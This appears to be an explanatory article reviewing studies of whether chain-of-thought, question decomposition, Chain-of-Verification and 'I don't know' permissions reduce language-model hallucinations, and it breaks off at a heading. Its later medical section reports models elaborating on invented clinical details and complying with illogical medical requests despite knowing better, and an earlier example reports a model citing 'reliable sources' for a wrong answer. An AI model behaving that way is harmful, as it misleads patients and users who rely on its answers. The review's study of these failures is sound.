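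One possible reason is that reasoning helps a model identify what a request requires without providing the facts needed to answer it. *Distortion Instead of Hallucination* (2026) raises the concern that a model in this position may distort what it knows or make something up instead of admitting it can't comply. For example, a model asked for a paper from 2024 might recognise that the only relevant paper it remembers is from 2019, and change the year to 2024.

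But *PhantomBench* did not find that more reasoning made fabrications more common, as we would expect if the reasoning itself caused them. OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B hallucinated less at its medium reasoning level than at its low one. At the medium and high levels, however, it often ran past the length limit before it finished, which makes the levels harder to compare.

Training may explain more of the difference. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), a survey, describes one study in which models hallucinated less after further training that combined example answers with reinforcement learning, which rewards answers that pass a check. Models that had only one of the two hallucinated more. Another study in the survey found that reinforcement learning often increased hallucinations even when training on example answers came first.

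Comparing a reasoning model with an ordinary one can't show how step-by-step reasoning affects fabrication, because the two usually differ in size and training as well. Reasoning models can also differ greatly from each other, as o3 and GPT-5 Thinking did in OpenAI's tests.

Changing the amount of reasoning within one model is a fairer test. *HalluWorld* (2026) tested two newer models this way, checking their answers against a defined artificial world. GPT-5.5's hallucination rate stayed between 4.8% and 5.0%, whether reasoning was off or at any of three levels. Claude Sonnet 4.6's rate was 7.2% without reasoning and between 7.7% and 8.1% with it. Most of the increase came from questions about causes, where its rate rose from 19.7% to 27.1% at the highest reasoning level. Because the questions concerned an artificial world, the test is weaker evidence about how reasoning affects invented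 names, dates and references.

Turning on reasoning helped Gemini 2.5, Qwen3 and the models that Calderon and colleagues tested with questions about real facts. *Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle*, an October 2026 survey by Yu, Li and colleagues, found no study showing, under matched conditions, that a specific change improved a model's reasoning while making it less factually reliable. Such a trade-off may still exist, but the absence of such a study is a reason to doubt that reasoning by itself makes models fabricate. Some reasoning models do fabricate more than some ordinary ones, so users are better off comparing test results for particular models than avoiding all reasoning models.

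### Whether reasoning hides mistakes

Even if reasoning makes false answers rarer, it may make the remaining ones harder to spot. Cheng, Su and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Obscures Hallucination Cues in Large Language Models* using automatic detectors, programs that estimate whether an answer is false without looking up the facts. Some examine the probabilities the model assigned to its words. Others use the model's stated confidence, or repeat the question and check whether the answers disagree.

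In a first experiment with multiple-choice science questions, step-by-step prompting raised the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B from 90.5% to 97.7%. But it also made the probabilities the model assigned to its answers less useful for detecting wrong ones. Comparing the probabilities of one right answer and one wrong answer would have identified the wrong one 86% of the time without step-by-step reasoning and 77% of the time with it.

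The main experiment covered 768 combinations of model, prompt, detector, dataset and scoring method, and the detectors did worse with chain of thought in 440 of them (57%). If chain of thought had no effect, about half would be worse by chance, so the overall effect was modest. Performance declined most for detectors that relied on the model's own assessment, and less for those that compared repeated answers.

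In one example of a faulty self-assessment, a model using one of the step-by-step prompts was asked for Walter Matthau's first film. It gave a wrong answer, which it attributed to "reliable sources such as IMDb and Wikipedia", and its stated certainty rose from 0.2 to 1.0.

Part of the decline may be a side effect of higher accuracy. If reasoning corrects the mistakes that were easiest to detect, the remaining ones will be harder to detect on average. Cheng and colleagues used mostly small open models that are now outdated, and did not test human readers.

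Studies suggest that a model's reasoning can mislead people too. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) showed participants chains of reasoning with deliberate errors. Participants who didn't notice an error trusted the model about as much as they did when the reasoning was sound, and omitted steps were the hardest errors to notice. Trust depended mostly on whether participants agreed with the model's answer. In a small study for *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), participants ended up agreeing with ChatGPT in nine of 13 cases where it was wrong. They considered its explanations important for judging whether it was reliable.

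Both results are only indirect evidence that a chain of thought makes fabrications harder for people to catch, because neither comes from showing people the same wrong answers with and without the reasoning. Cheng and colleagues made that comparison for software.

A right answer doesn't mean the reasoning is right. In *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps*, Nie, Deng and colleagues (2026) had small reasoning models answer questions from news articles. For Qwen3-1.7B, the article supported 92% of the final answers, but only 28% of the chains of thought were free of unsupported sentences. The gap is partly due to a stricter test for the chains, since one unsupported sentence made even a long chain fail. When Nie and colleagues looked only at the steps that mattered most to the answer, 53% of the chains passed. A user who copies a date from the reasoning needs to check it separately, even if the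 final answer is correct.

### What the phrase adds to a model that already reasons

Typing "think step by step" adds little when a model already reasons by itself. In the Wharton tests, the phrase improved average accuracy by 2.9% for o3-mini and 3.1% for o4-mini, and reduced it by 3.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The number of questions that Gemini got right all 25 times fell by 13.1%. Replies took 20% to 80% longer, typically an extra 10 to 20 seconds. Meincke and colleagues conclude that the small gains rarely justify the wait, and OpenAI also advises against the phrase.

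These models date from 2025, and the tests again measured accuracy on multiple-choice questions, so they don't rule out an effect on fabrication in newer models. But there is no obvious reason to expect a large one, because the model already thinks step by step without the instruction.

Switching on a chatbot's thinking mode is different from typing "think step by step". It makes the model use reasoning that it was trained to do, and the experiments with Gemini, GPT-5 and Qwen found that this kind of reasoning helps factual recall. The evidence for using thinking mode, where it is available, is therefore better than the evidence for adding the phrase to a prompt.

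Asking the model to show its working can still be useful for a calculation, because the user can check each line. In the pencil example, anyone can confirm that 14 × 24 is 336. But if the model explains at length why Pennington entered the Hall of Fame in 2019, the user still has to look up the year.

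## Breaking a question into smaller ones

In decomposition, the prompt tells a model to break a question into smaller ones and answer each one, whereas step-by-step prompting lets the model write any kind of steps.

Breaking a question into smaller ones is meant for questions that a model gets wrong even though it knows all the facts involved. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) credits Ofir Press and colleagues with naming this the compositionality gap. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (November 2026) tested three small models on 20 questions that each linked two facts. All three could answer nearly all the single-fact questions, but they got only 11 to 14 of the 20 linked questions right, depending on the model and the wording. They often stopped halfway, for example by answering "Denmark" when asked for the capital of Hamlet's country. In a multilingual test,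 *Do Language Models Reason Across Languages?* (2026) found that models failed up to 18% of linked questions after answering both parts correctly.

### How the splitting works

The simplest version, which Press and colleagues introduced in 2022 as Self-Ask, takes place in one response. The model writes a follow-up question, answers it, and continues until it can answer the original. *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) gives an example of a very similar method. Asked whether the band The Shins formed before Paramore, the model first writes and answers a question about when The Shins formed (1996), then one about when Paramore formed (2004), and concludes that the answer is yes.

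Another version puts each smaller question in a separate conversation. Madhwal, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposed Prompting Does Not Fix Knowledge Gaps*, use the question of which founding member of the European Union has the northernmost capital. In the first conversation, the model is asked to name the founding members. Software copies the answer into a second conversation, where the model is asked for their capitals. In a third, it is asked which of those capitals is farthest north. None of the three conversations contains the original question. The model then receives all the answers in a final prompt, with an instruction to combine them.

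If the model lists the six countries that founded the European Communities in the 1950s, it should arrive at Berlin and answer Germany. If it lists the twelve countries that were members when the European Union was formed in 1993, it should arrive at Copenhagen and answer Denmark. The model can't correct the list in the conversation about capitals, because that conversation doesn't include the question the list was supposed to answer.

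Chain-of-Verification starts from a finished draft. *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which a user asks for politicians born in New York City, and the draft names Hillary Clinton, Donald Trump and Michael Bloomberg, among others. The model turns the draft into checking questions, such as "Where was Hillary Clinton born?", and answers them without seeing the draft. It answers Chicago for Clinton, Queens for Trump and Boston for Bloomberg, then rewrites the list, keeping Trump and dropping the other two.

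### Why the model should not see its draft

If the checking prompt includes a draft with the false claim that Clinton was born in New York, the model is more likely to answer "New York" again, so the check may repeat the mistake.

Dhuliawala and colleagues tested this on Llama 65B, which Meta released in 2023, by varying what the prompt included. In the joint version, the model wrote the checking questions and their answers together, with the draft in the prompt. In the two-step version, it answered all the questions in one new prompt without the draft. In the factored version, it answered each question in a separate prompt that left out both the draft and the other answers.

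| Share of items or facts that were right | Draft only | Joint | Two-step | Factored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lists of people by profession and birthplace | 17% | 29% | 36% | 32% |
| Harder lists, such as orchids native to Vietnam | 12% | 15% | 21% | 22% |
| Biographies | 55.9% | 60.8% | not tested | 63.7% |

Hiding the draft helped in every comparison, but on the easier lists and the biographies, most of the improvement came from the checking itself. On the harder lists, the paper's counts of right and wrong items don't match its percentages for the two-step and factored versions, so those two figures are less certain. For biographies, adding a separate prompt to compare each checking answer with the draft raised the score further, to 71.4%.

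Checking also removed some correct answers. On the easier lists, the two-step version cut the average number of wrong names from 2.95 to 0.68, but also cut the number of right names from 0.59 to 0.38. The results were better for biographies: multiplying the scores by the average number of facts suggests that the best version kept about nine supported facts per biography and cut the unsupported ones from about seven to between three and four.

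The method works when the checking questions are easier than the original one. Only about 17% of the names in Llama's draft lists were right, but it correctly answered about 70% of the checking questions about individual names. To list politicians born in Boston, a model has to search its memory by birthplace, but a checking question gives it the name, so it only has to recall the birthplace.

The wording of the check matters too. ChatGPT, then running GPT-3.5, gave the Japanese politician Fumio Kishida's birth date as 29 July 1957, but answered yes when asked whether he was born on 27 July 1957. A yes-or-no question repeats the claim being checked, which defeats the purpose of hiding the draft from the model. On the harder lists, the factored version scored 19% with yes-or-no questions and 22% with open ones.

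These results are more than three years old, and Llama 65B had not been trained to follow instructions, so the researchers had to show it worked examples of each step. The method also relies entirely on what the model knows. *Reducing Hallucinations in Large Language Models Through Integrated Self-Verification and Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) warns that in specialised fields such as engineering, the method may confirm a wrong answer.

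### Whether the steps drive the answer

Radhakrishnan and colleagues studied whether a model's written reasoning drives its answer, a property they call faithfulness. Faithful reasoning can still be false. If a model writes that The Shins formed in 2006 and therefore concludes that Paramore came first, its reasoning is faithful, but both the reasoning and the answer are wrong.

Researchers tested a 2023 version of Anthropic's Claude on 1,200 multiple-choice questions. To measure faithfulness, they inserted a mistake into the model's reasoning, had it continue from there, and recorded whether its final answer changed. They also tested whether a user's hint at a wrong answer would mislead the model.

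| Method | Accuracy | Answers changed by an inserted mistake | Accuracy lost after a wrong hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step by step | 86.0% | 9.6% | 21.3 points |
| Smaller questions in one response | 85.6% | 28.7% | 29.1 points |
| Smaller questions in separate conversations | 81.8% | 33.6% | 9.2 points |

Answering each smaller question in a separate conversation produced the most faithful reasoning on these measures but the lowest accuracy of the three methods. The model couldn't see the hint while answering the smaller questions, which probably reduced the hint's effect in the same way that hiding a draft helps. But it also couldn't see useful context, and it sometimes wrote a smaller question that made no sense by itself.

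This faithfulness helps people who check the intermediate answers, because an error in one is more likely to mean the final answer is wrong. Ordinary step-by-step reasoning would have been better for people who read only the final answer.

### How errors multiply

If a question has four independent parts and the model gets each right 90% of the time, the chance that all four are right is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 66%. At 95% per part it is 81%, and at 99% it is 96%. If the model answers the whole question correctly 70% of the time when asked directly, it has to get each of the four parts right about 91.5% of the time to match that. Breaking up the question therefore helps only if the parts are much easier than the whole, or if someone can catch the errors along the way.

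Madhwal and colleagues give an example of an early error spoiling a later step. They asked Gemini 2.5 Pro when the artist behind the cover of *The Savage Frontier* was born. It gave the right date, 5 August 1948, when asked directly. When it answered the question in parts, it named the wrong artist, Keith Parkinson instead of Larry Elmore, and then gave a birth date for Parkinson.

The direct answer was right even though the model failed to name the artist when asked. Madhwal and colleagues suggest that models sometimes reach a right answer by a shortcut, without knowing the facts in between. Making the model go through those facts can turn a right answer into a wrong one.

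The multiplication assumes that errors are independent, that every step is equally reliable and that the model never corrects itself. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, tested how well models keep up a simple task over many steps. They gave each model a list of words with a number for each, then named one word at a time and asked for the running total. Qwen3-32B was almost always right on the first word, but by the 15th word, fewer than half of its runs were still error-free. At a constant 99% accuracy per step, about 86% of runs would have been error-free at that point.

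Part of the decline came from the model's own earlier mistakes. When the researchers planted wrong totals earlier in the conversation, models, including larger ones, made more mistakes later. Telling a model to check itself didn't fully solve the problem. Removing the earlier turns from view reduced it, which is another argument for separate conversations. That argument may be weaker for reasoning models, because Qwen3 models with thinking switched on did not have the problem.

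### Tests on newer models

Madhwal and colleagues published the most useful recent test in February 2026. They asked nine models 1,433 questions from six collections, without search. Each model answered every question directly, then in smaller parts, first within one response and then across separate conversations. The researchers supplied the smaller questions and checked them by hand, so the models could not fail by splitting a question badly.

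| Accuracy by question set | Llama 3.3 70B, direct | One response | Separate | GPT-5.1, direct | One response | Separate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bamboogle | 45.5% | 72.4% | 68.3% | 84.6% | 87.8% | 87.0% |
| Mintaka | 61.6% | 69.6% | 74.3% | 86.2% | 86.9% | 82.2% |
| HotpotQA | 41.3% | 46.0% | 42.8% | 73.7% | 72.5% | 70.7% |
| CRAG | 41.7% | 49.1% | 52.1% | 65.0% | 63.8% | 62.0% |
| FRAMES | 26.6% | 39.2% | 40.6% | 72.4% | 72.1% | 65.9% |
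| MuSiQue | 24.5% | 34.0% | 31.2% | 53.9% | 54.3% | 46.1% |

Llama improved on every set. Splitting the question within one response made little difference for GPT-5.1, and splitting it across separate conversations lowered the model's accuracy on five of the six sets. Gemini 2.5 Pro showed a similar pattern. The prompts told the models always to answer, so nearly every correct answer they lost was replaced by a wrong one.

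Madhwal and colleagues suggest that the strongest models already break questions down internally. The test's design supports this explanation but also exaggerates the smaller models' gains. The direct prompt asked for only the answer, on a single line, so a model without built-in reasoning could not work through the question first. GPT-5.1 had its reasoning set to medium and could work through the parts before answering. The one-response version also included worked examples, which the direct prompt lacked. Llama's gains therefore show the advantage of splitting a question over answering it immediately, and ordinary step-by-step prompting might have produced some of them.

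Users would also have to write the smaller questions themselves or leave that to the model. When the researchers had another model, Qwen2.5-72B, write them, 103 of the 120 sets they checked by hand were valid. The other 17, about one in seven, would have misled the model before it answered anything.

Splitting a question can still help flag wrong answers. On four of the six sets, when GPT-5.1's direct answer differed from the one it gave after splitting the question within a single response, the direct answer was wrong 66% to 86% of the time. These disagreements flagged 32% to 63% of all its wrong direct answers. The rest were missed because both methods gave the same wrong answer.

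A disagreement doesn't reveal the right answer, however. In 67% of GPT-5.1's disagreements, both answers were wrong. For example, when asked directly for the area of the largest city in Punjab, the model answered 159 square kilometres. It answered 1,772 when it took the question in parts, but the answer key gave 310. Splitting the question worked as intended, because the model correctly identified the city as Lahore, but it still gave the wrong area.

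### Splitting claims for fact-checking

Fact-checking software often splits a long statement into single claims and checks each one. The results are mixed, partly because splitting helps only if the software also finds evidence for each claim. *CREDENCE* (2026) says that splitting helped two earlier systems, ProgramFC and SAFE, which search separately for each part. It also says that splitting too finely can do harm. If the software splits "The trial enrolled 400 patients, but only half finished it", the second part no longer makes clear what they finished.

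In *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026), splitting a claim raised the score by about 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1 when each part came with its own evidence. When every part came with the same evidence as the whole claim, splitting made almost no difference on the same data and lowered the score by about 0.07 on another dataset.

Older results are also mixed. *MiniCheck* (2024) found that checking claims in parts barely changed GPT-4's accuracy but took two to four times as much computing. *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification* (2025) reports that the benefit varies with the length of the text and the strength of the model doing the checking.

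Splitting a question before a web search carries a similar risk. *Question Decomposition for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) found that splitting improved search results for questions that combine several facts, but could make them worse for questions that were already specific, because the extra searches brought in distracting material.

### What it costs to do by hand

Asking a chatbot to split a question into smaller ones within one response adds only a sentence to the prompt. It is worth trying with a small model or one with thinking switched off. Models that already reason have little to gain, judging by GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, though newer versions have since replaced both.

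Separate conversations take much more work. The question about European capitals needs four prompts instead of one, and the user has to copy each answer into the next prompt. In the tests by Madhwal and colleagues, software did the copying, and generating both a direct answer and a split one to compare them used more than five times as much text as the direct answer alone. GPT-5.1 generally did worse with separate conversations, so someone using a strong model has little reason to do this by hand.

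Full Chain-of-Verification is slower still. For a draft with ten claims, a user needs one prompt for the draft, one for the checking questions, ten for the answers, each in a new chat, and one for the revision, or 13 prompts in all. The version that scored best on biographies adds a comparison for each claim, which brings the total to 23. If the chatbot remembers earlier chats, the user also has to turn that feature off, or the draft may influence the checks.

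In a shorter version that keeps the most useful parts, the user picks the one or two claims that matter most and asks about each in a new chat, with an open question that doesn't mention the draft's answer. But typing "Where was Michael Bloomberg born?" into a search engine takes no longer, and the search can find the answer even if the model never learned it.

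## Telling the model it may say "I don't know"

In a test reported in OpenAI's 2025 preprint, DeepSeek-V3 gave three wrong dates in May 2025 when asked for Adam Kalai's birthday only "if you know". The prompt set a format for the date (day, then month) but included no instruction for what to write if the model didn't know.

The preprint reports similar failures on a second question, which asked how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK" and told the model to give just the number, with no commentary, if it knew. The right answer is 1, but DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten attempts. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Meta AI did about as badly, with answers as high as 7. The instruction to give no commentary ruled out spelling the word letter by letter, and arguably ruled out "I'm not sure."

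The usual version of this trick is to add "If you don't know, say so" to the prompt. This makes replies such as "I don't know" more likely, and can do so even on questions the model would have answered correctly.

As in the invented example of Prompt A and Prompt B, the share of answers that are wrong falls only if the answers the model withholds would have been wrong more often than the ones it still gives. This requires something inside the model to differ between questions it can answer and questions it can't.

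### Why models answer when they should abstain

*The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) looked for such a difference in ten fairly small open models from the Qwen, Gemma, Llama, Ministral and Phi families. Half of the questions had answers, and the rest either concerned things nobody knows or came with texts that left out the necessary information.

Nguyen and colleagues compared a model's scores for the possible first words of its response. They subtracted the highest score among words that usually begin an abstention, such as "Unfortunately" or "Unknown", from the highest score among all other words. A positive difference, or margin, means the model is leaning towards an answer. The sign of the margin matched whether the model then answered or abstained in 97.6% of cases.

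The margin tended to be lower for unanswerable questions. In a random pair of one answerable and one unanswerable question, the answerable one had the higher margin about 81% of the time. But the margin was positive for 27% of the unanswerable questions, ranging from 11% for one Qwen model to 41% for one Gemma model.

A model passes text through a stack of layers, and the components in each layer add to or subtract from the margin. Nguyen and colleagues strengthened and weakened components to find the ones that mattered, typically about 5% of the total. Components that push towards an answer were more common in the earlier layers. Those that push towards abstention tended to act later, often too weakly to reverse the earlier push. Even when a model abstained, the margin usually favoured an answer until about 80% of the way through the layers.

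One question asked whether simple tools, data sharing and patient engagement could improve the monitoring of people with multiple sclerosis. The dataset treats this as an open research problem, but Llama 3.2 3B answered yes. Its margin was +7.94, and a single component had contributed +8.27. Without that contribution, the model would have leaned very slightly towards abstaining. (Many doctors might have answered yes too, so the "unanswerable" labels are open to dispute.)

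With the abstention components strengthened up to threefold, the models leaned towards answering 19.7% of unanswerable questions, down from 29.6%. They also leaned towards abstaining on 41.5% of answerable questions, up from 32.0%. The test had equal numbers of both kinds of question, so the total number of mistakes hardly changed.

A small program trained to read the circuit's activity judged 81.4% of the questions correctly, against 69.2% for the margin, and reduced needless abstentions from 32.0% to 12.7%. The models therefore contained more information about which questions were answerable than their behaviour reflected. A chatbot user cannot access that activity and can only change the prompt.

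These experiments altered the models' internals, so it is a guess that permission in a prompt to say "I don't know" works like strengthening the abstention components. They also left out questions that have an answer the model doesn't know, such as the one about Kalai's birthday.

### What an explicit instruction did

Hintsanen (2026), in *Hallucination as Output-Boundary Misclassification*, tested a written instruction telling three older OpenAI models to abstain when the evidence was insufficient. The test had 50 questions in five groups of ten, and only one group came with a text that properly supported an answer. In the other four groups, the text was missing or irrelevant, two sources contradicted each other, the text covered the right topic without giving the answer, or the prompt demanded a confident answer to an unanswerable question. Hintsanen counted abstention as the right response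 to all 40 of these questions.

| 50 questions | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4o mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucinated, no instruction | 50% | 38% | 30% |
| Hallucinated, with instruction | 6% | 0% | 0% |
| Abstained, no instruction | 30% | 42% | 50% |
| Abstained, with instruction | 76% | 82% | 82% |
| Right answer or right abstention, no instruction | 50% | 62% | 70% |
| Right answer or right abstention, with instruction | 94% | 98% | 98% |

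GPT-4o mini picked a side on all ten questions with contradictory sources, but abstained on all ten when told it may say "I don't know". The instruction also stopped it from giving in to demands for a confident answer, which had previously worked on five of ten questions.

The scores are less impressive than they look because the test had four unanswerable questions for every answerable one, so a program that always abstained would have scored 80% without hallucinating. Only the ten answerable questions could reveal needless abstention, and GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini each declined one of them. With so few questions, each model's true rate of needless abstention could be anywhere from under 1% to more than 40%.

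Hintsanen's larger test can't measure needless abstention, because Hintsanen counted every answer as a hallucination, even a correct one. The test used 100 questions from TruthfulQA, a set built around popular misconceptions, and supplied no text to answer from. The three models answered all 100 questions without the instruction. With it, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini abstained on all 100, and GPT-3.5 Turbo abstained on 62.

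The two newer models followed the instruction perfectly and answered none of these questions, though they presumably could have answered some correctly. That would be a poor result for someone using a chatbot without a source document. "Abstain if the evidence is insufficient" suits questions about a supplied document. Without one, a model can reasonably treat it as an instruction to answer nothing, so "say so if you don't know" is the safer wording.

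Hintsanen also tried a software gate that doesn't depend on the model following instructions. The gate submits the question three times and measures how well the answers agree (A), measures how little the answer changes when the question is rephrased (P), and checks how many of the answer's words appear in the supplied text (C). Each score runs from 0 to 1, and the gate blocks the answer if 1 − (A + P + C)/3 exceeds 0.55.

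The gate blocked none of the answerable questions. But when sources contradicted each other, it let GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini answer 70% of the time, because a model that picks one side and sticks to it scores well on all three measures. Adding the gate to the instruction didn't change the two newer models' results on the 50 questions, but it reduced GPT-3.5 Turbo's hallucinations from 6% to 4%. In the larger test, the gate raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's abstentions from 62 to 100. This kind of software is therefore mainly useful for models that follow instructions badly.

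### Picking "I don't know" from a list

Models are much less likely to abstain when the prompt includes plausible wrong answers. In *CLEAR*, Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026) gave 17 models multiple-choice medical questions from Indian entrance exams, US licensing exams and real cases in the medical journal *JAMA*. They removed the right answer, left three wrong ones and added a way to abstain.

The wording of that option made a large difference. On the *JAMA* cases, GPT-5.2 chose "None of the above" about half the time, "I need assistance" 20% of the time, and "I don't know" 25% of the time. Random guessing among four options would also produce "I don't know" 25% of the time.

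Guo and colleagues then offered both "None of the above" and "I don't know", telling the models to choose the first if they could rule out every answer and the second if they weren't certain. On average, the models chose "I don't know" for 8% of the Indian exam questions, 9% of the US ones and 5% of the *JAMA* cases. They chose a wrong answer for 63%, 52% and 71% respectively. GPT-5.2 chose "I don't know" in fewer than 1% of cases.

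Adding "I don't know" drew uncertain choices away from the other options, as it should, in only four of the 17 models. In the rest, choices mostly moved between "None of the above" and the wrong answers, in either direction. GPT-5.2 chose wrong answers 3 points more often on the *JAMA* cases and 2 points less often on the US exam questions. Guo and colleagues write in their abstract that including the option increases wrong choices, but their results support that only for some models and question sets.

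Chain of thought helped somewhat when "None of the above" was the right choice, raising how often models chose it by 8.5 points on the Indian questions, 4.0 on the US ones and 2.4 on the *JAMA* cases. It didn't make the "I don't know" option more dependable. With chain of thought, adding that option raised GPT-5.2's wrong choices by 7 points on the US questions and lowered them by 6 on the *JAMA* cases. Chain of thought also cut GPT-5.2's accuracy by 10 to 13 points when the right answer was available.

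A multiple-choice exam question implies that one of the listed answers is correct, and a model that treats this as given will pick the most likely one. An open question doesn't imply this. *CLEAR* is therefore better evidence about prompts that list possible answers ("Is this rash eczema, psoriasis or ringworm?") than about permission to say "I don't know" in general. Such a list can steer a model towards a wrong answer even if it ends with "or don't you know?"

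*AbstentionBench: Reasoning LLMs fail on unanswerable questions* (Kirichenko and colleagues, 2025) tests abstention on a wider range of questions. Nguyen and colleagues cite it with two other evaluations as evidence that even leading models fail to abstain reliably when a question concerns an unknown future, rests on a false premise, lacks context or is too vague. They add that neither larger models nor longer reasoning reliably solves the problem. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (Ling, Liu and colleagues, 2025) cites AbstentionBench's finding that fine-tuning (further training) reduced abstention performance by 24%. This is consistent with the modest benefit in *CLEAR* if training a model to reason has different effects from asking an ordinary model to write out its steps.

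### Abstaining when the model could have answered

Ling and colleagues studied the opposite mistake, answering "Unknown" when the answer can be determined. The current version of their paper tests three small commercial models from 2026: DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GPT-5.4-nano and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. The models read a set of statements and judged whether a conclusion was true or false. When Ling and colleagues added "Unknown" as a third option, which was never correct, the models chose it 34.5% of the time, and average accuracy fell by 19.8 points. GPT-5.4-nano did worst, with its accuracy falling from 61.9% to 23.2% on one set of questions.

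Ling and colleagues call this "abstention inflation" and judge it mainly by the lost accuracy. Their figures also allow a rough count of the wrong answers that the option prevented, assuming that every reply that was neither right nor "Unknown" was wrong:

| Average on true/false questions | Without "Unknown" | With "Unknown" |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 79.4% | 59.5% |
| Error rate | about 21% | about 6% |
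| Error share among answers | about 21% | about 9% |

Giving the models the option to say "I don't know" removed about 20 right answers and about 15 wrong ones per 100 questions. That is worthwhile if a wrong answer does more than about 1.4 times as much harm as a right answer does good. The models abstained too often overall, but they abstained more often on questions they were likely to get wrong.

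True/false questions also make abstention look unusually harmful to accuracy. A blind guess is right half the time, so a model that abstains instead of guessing gives up one right answer for every wrong one it avoids. When the question asks for someone's birthday, a model gives up almost no right answers by abstaining, because a blind guess is almost never right.

Ling and colleagues repeated the questions that the models had answered with "Unknown", this time without that option. The models got about 66% right, which Ling and colleagues take as proof that the models could answer. But if a model guesses at random whenever it doesn't know the answer, 66% means that it knew only about a third of the answers.

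The word "Unknown" itself hardly mattered. When Ling and colleagues replaced it with "Triangular" or "Cerulean", the models chose the random word almost as often, and the abstention rate changed by at most 6.2 points. One model's output gave "a placeholder for uncertainty" as the reason for choosing "Cerulean".

Ling and colleagues conclude that models may have learned to imitate abstention instead of expressing real uncertainty. Part of the effect has a simpler explanation. Both sets of logic questions originally had "Unknown" as a third label, as do many similar tests, so a model given the options "True, False, Cerulean" could infer that "Cerulean" means "Unknown". That would explain why it treats the word as an abstention, but not why it abstains on questions it can solve.

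An automatic check of the models' reasoning found that in 40.6% of the needless abstentions, the chain of thought had reached the right conclusion before the model answered "Unknown", and in another 37.4% it had reached a wrong one. Asking the models why they had abstained didn't help, because at least 94.6% of the time their explanation was that the question had no answer. A user who gets an unexpected "I don't know" may do better to ask for the model's best guess and check it than to ask why it declined.

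On ordinary multiple-choice questions, adding "Unknown" as an option changed accuracy by at most 4.2 points, and the models rarely chose it. This agrees with *CLEAR*. Because models can largely ignore the option in one format and choose it far too often in another, results from one kind of test don't reliably predict results from another.

Some models abstain a great deal without any permission. Robertson, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *KGHaluBench*, asked 25 models for short overviews of randomly chosen people, places, works and other subjects. A typical prompt asked for about 200 words on Robin Williams, including occupation, place of birth and children. Nothing in the prompt invited the model to decline. The table gives the share of questions each model declined and the share of its remaining responses that appeared to describe the wrong subject altogether:

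| Model | Declined | Wrong subject, among responses given |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-oss-20B | 55.9% | 49.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | 49.7% | 7.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 49.4% | 13.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 31.2% | 43.6% |
| GPT-5 | 10.1% | 8.2% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 2.5% | 60.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.3% | 10.8% |

Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B each described the right subject in 38.8% of all their responses. Llama declined to answer far more often, so it described the wrong subject on only 30.0% of all questions, compared with 58.7% for Gemma. In this comparison, abstention roughly halved the errors with no apparent loss of right answers.

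But a model that often declines to answer can still give bad answers the rest of the time. GPT-oss-20B declined more than half the questions and still described the wrong subject in about half of its other responses. GPT-4.1 almost never declined and did much better. The software that made these judgments agreed with human judges about 79% of the time, so small differences between models mean little.

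A sentence allowing the model to say "I don't know" has the most room to help with a model like GPT-4.1, which hardly ever declined to answer on its own. With a model like GPT-5-mini, which declined half the questions without being told it could, the sentence could mostly remove useful answers. Robertson and colleagues tested neither case, and newer models have replaced both. Users can roughly check their own chatbot by asking it ten questions they know the answers to, with and without the sentence, and counting how many right answers disappear when the sentence is added.

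### Warnings about invented medical details

Some advice blogs claim that a simple instruction cuts hallucinations by "22 to 36 points" and credit the figure to a "Nature study". The lower number probably comes from a 2025 paper by Mahmud Omar and colleagues in *Communications Medicine*, another journal from *Nature*'s publisher. The paper measured something narrower than the blogs suggest.

Omar's team wrote 300 short patient cases, each containing one invented detail, such as a fake lab test, physical sign or disease. They gave the cases to six models. According to the AI vendor Respan, the models repeated or elaborated on the invented detail 65.9% of the time on average. Adding a one-line caution to the prompt reduced that to 44.2%. Changing the models' randomness setting did not help.

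Medical Economics (2025) reported that the rates without the caution ranged from 50% to 82.7%, and that the caution cut GPT-4o's rate from 53% to 23%. That is a fall of 30 points, so the figure of 36 matches neither GPT-4o's result nor the average. It could be the result for one of the other five models or come from a different study.

The user supplied the original falsehood in these tests, and a model failed if it accepted a made-up syndrome and began explaining it. Mount Sinai's *AI Chatbots Can Run With Medical Misinformation, Study Finds* quotes the warning that "a single misleading phrase can prompt a confident yet entirely wrong answer." The result is relevant to someone who pastes in notes that may contain mistakes, but it is weaker evidence about whether a caution stops a model from inventing a date in reply to an ordinary question.

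Every case contained an invented detail, so a model that questioned every unfamiliar term would have done well, even if it also questioned rare diseases that exist. With the caution, the six models still accepted the invented detail in more than 40% of cases.

*New Model, Old Risks?* (Omar, Agbareia and colleagues, 2025) reports GPT-5's results on the group's tests. Without the caution, GPT-5 accepted invented details 65% of the time, compared with 53% for the older GPT-4o, according to Respan.

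A lack of information doesn't fully explain why models accept false premises. Mass General Brigham's *Large Language Models Prioritize Helpfulness Over Accuracy in Medical Contexts* describes a study in which models overwhelmingly complied with illogical medical requests even though they had the information to recognise the problem. Guo and colleagues give the example of requests that treated a drug's brand name and generic name as two different drugs. Permission to say "I don't know" may not help much here, because the model already has the information it needs. An instruction to point out anything in the request that looks wrong would fit the problem better.

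### "Do not make things up"

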